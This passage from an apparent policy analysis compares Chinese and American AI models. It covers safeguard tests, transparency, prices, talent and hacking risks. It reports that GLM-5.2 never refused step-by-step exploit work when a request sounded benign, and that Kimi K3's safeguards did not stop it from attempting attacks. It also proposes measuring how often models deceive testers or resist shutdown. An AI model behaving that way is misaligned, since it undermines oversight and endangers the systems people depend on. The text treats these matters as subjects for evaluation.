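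CAISI's own tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but in ten trials where the request did not sound malicious, it never refused to work step by step on exploiting a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of the publicly known attacks on agents hijacked it. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

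Because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, testing it for dangerous abilities before release matters more than improving its refusal rate.

A recent paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", Thorbecke reports. At least one leading Chinese developer therefore recognises the danger, but outsiders can learn little from the warning about which tests the company runs or what result would make it delay a release.

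Xu said in September that China's progress was relatively transparent because most of its models were open. Outsiders can indeed examine the finished models. CAISI downloaded and tested GLM-5.2 without asking Zhipu, which nobody could do with a closed American model. But open weights do not reveal what happened inside the company during training. OpenAI promised in September to report regularly on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Without similar reports from Chinese companies, outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese models rarely misbehave in the laboratory or the companies are not disclosing it.

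Researchers could test Xu's assumption by comparing each Chinese model with an older American one of similar ability. On hacking, for example, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are a good match. If both deceived testers or resisted shutdown about equally often in the same situations, capability would seem to drive the danger, and Chinese laboratories should expect to meet each problem a few months after American ones do. If the Chinese model misbehaved more, its developer would have less time than the lag in capability suggests. If it misbehaved much less, that would support those who think the danger is still distant for China.

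### What the lag costs

Being a few months behind has not stopped Chinese companies from winning customers. Even the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint November report strongly critical of China, found that Americans already used Chinese open-weight models across the economy because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

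Price explains much of this. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 about $15 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for an older Claude model. These figures use advertised prices, which may not cover the developers' costs. They suggest that the lag mainly prevents Chinese companies from charging the high prices that the leader can, and from winning customers whose work needs the very best model.

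China's lag also makes it harder to hire the people who might help it catch up. Qian reports that salaries at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of those at American ones, and that 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still doing so in 2025. She also doubts that China's abundant electricity and data will make up for its lack of advanced chips. Her evidence suggests that a government order to go faster would have little effect by itself.

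The strongest argument that lagging behind makes China less secure concerns hacking. In July 2026, American models could break into software that Kimi K3 could not, and Minister Chen Yixin fears that foreigners will use such models against China's infrastructure. AISI counts the months of lag as time to prepare, but that lag hurts Chinese defenders if they cannot use the best closed models, because attackers may get better tools first. A domestic model as good as the American ones would help Chinese defenders find weaknesses sooner.

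This is a stronger reason to build better defensive tools, and perhaps to seek access to foreign ones, than to loosen safety rules across the industry. Many successful attacks exploit old flaws that the owner never fixed, and China could fix those without a better model. Releasing a stronger model with open weights would also give it to people who wanted to attack Chinese systems.

Advocates of faster AI development can use almost any measurement of the gap between China and the United States to support their case. In China, they cite the gap as a reason to hurry. In the United States, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the White House adviser David Sacks cited Kimi K3's success to argue that America must not slow down through excessive regulation. When Qian asked people in Washington how large an American lead would be enough, nobody had a clear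 answer. Chinese advocates should likewise have to say how small the gap must become before they would accept stricter rules.

If falling behind mainly endangers security, China's lag should grow with each release as American AI speeds up its own development. To show this, testers would have to use the same private tests each time. The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch's average lag rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026, while AISI's fell, and most of the measurements predate any acceleration in the summer of 2026. Advocates of speed would also have a stronger case if there were evidence that foreign attackers had used frontier models to break into well-maintained Chinese systems, and that defenders with Chinese models could not have found the flaws in time.

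The view that China is mainly losing income would be stronger if the lag stayed steady, or if tests showed that defenders using a six-month-old model can find and fix most of the flaws that the newest model can exploit. Epoch or AISI could run such tests now, using pairs of models they have already measured.
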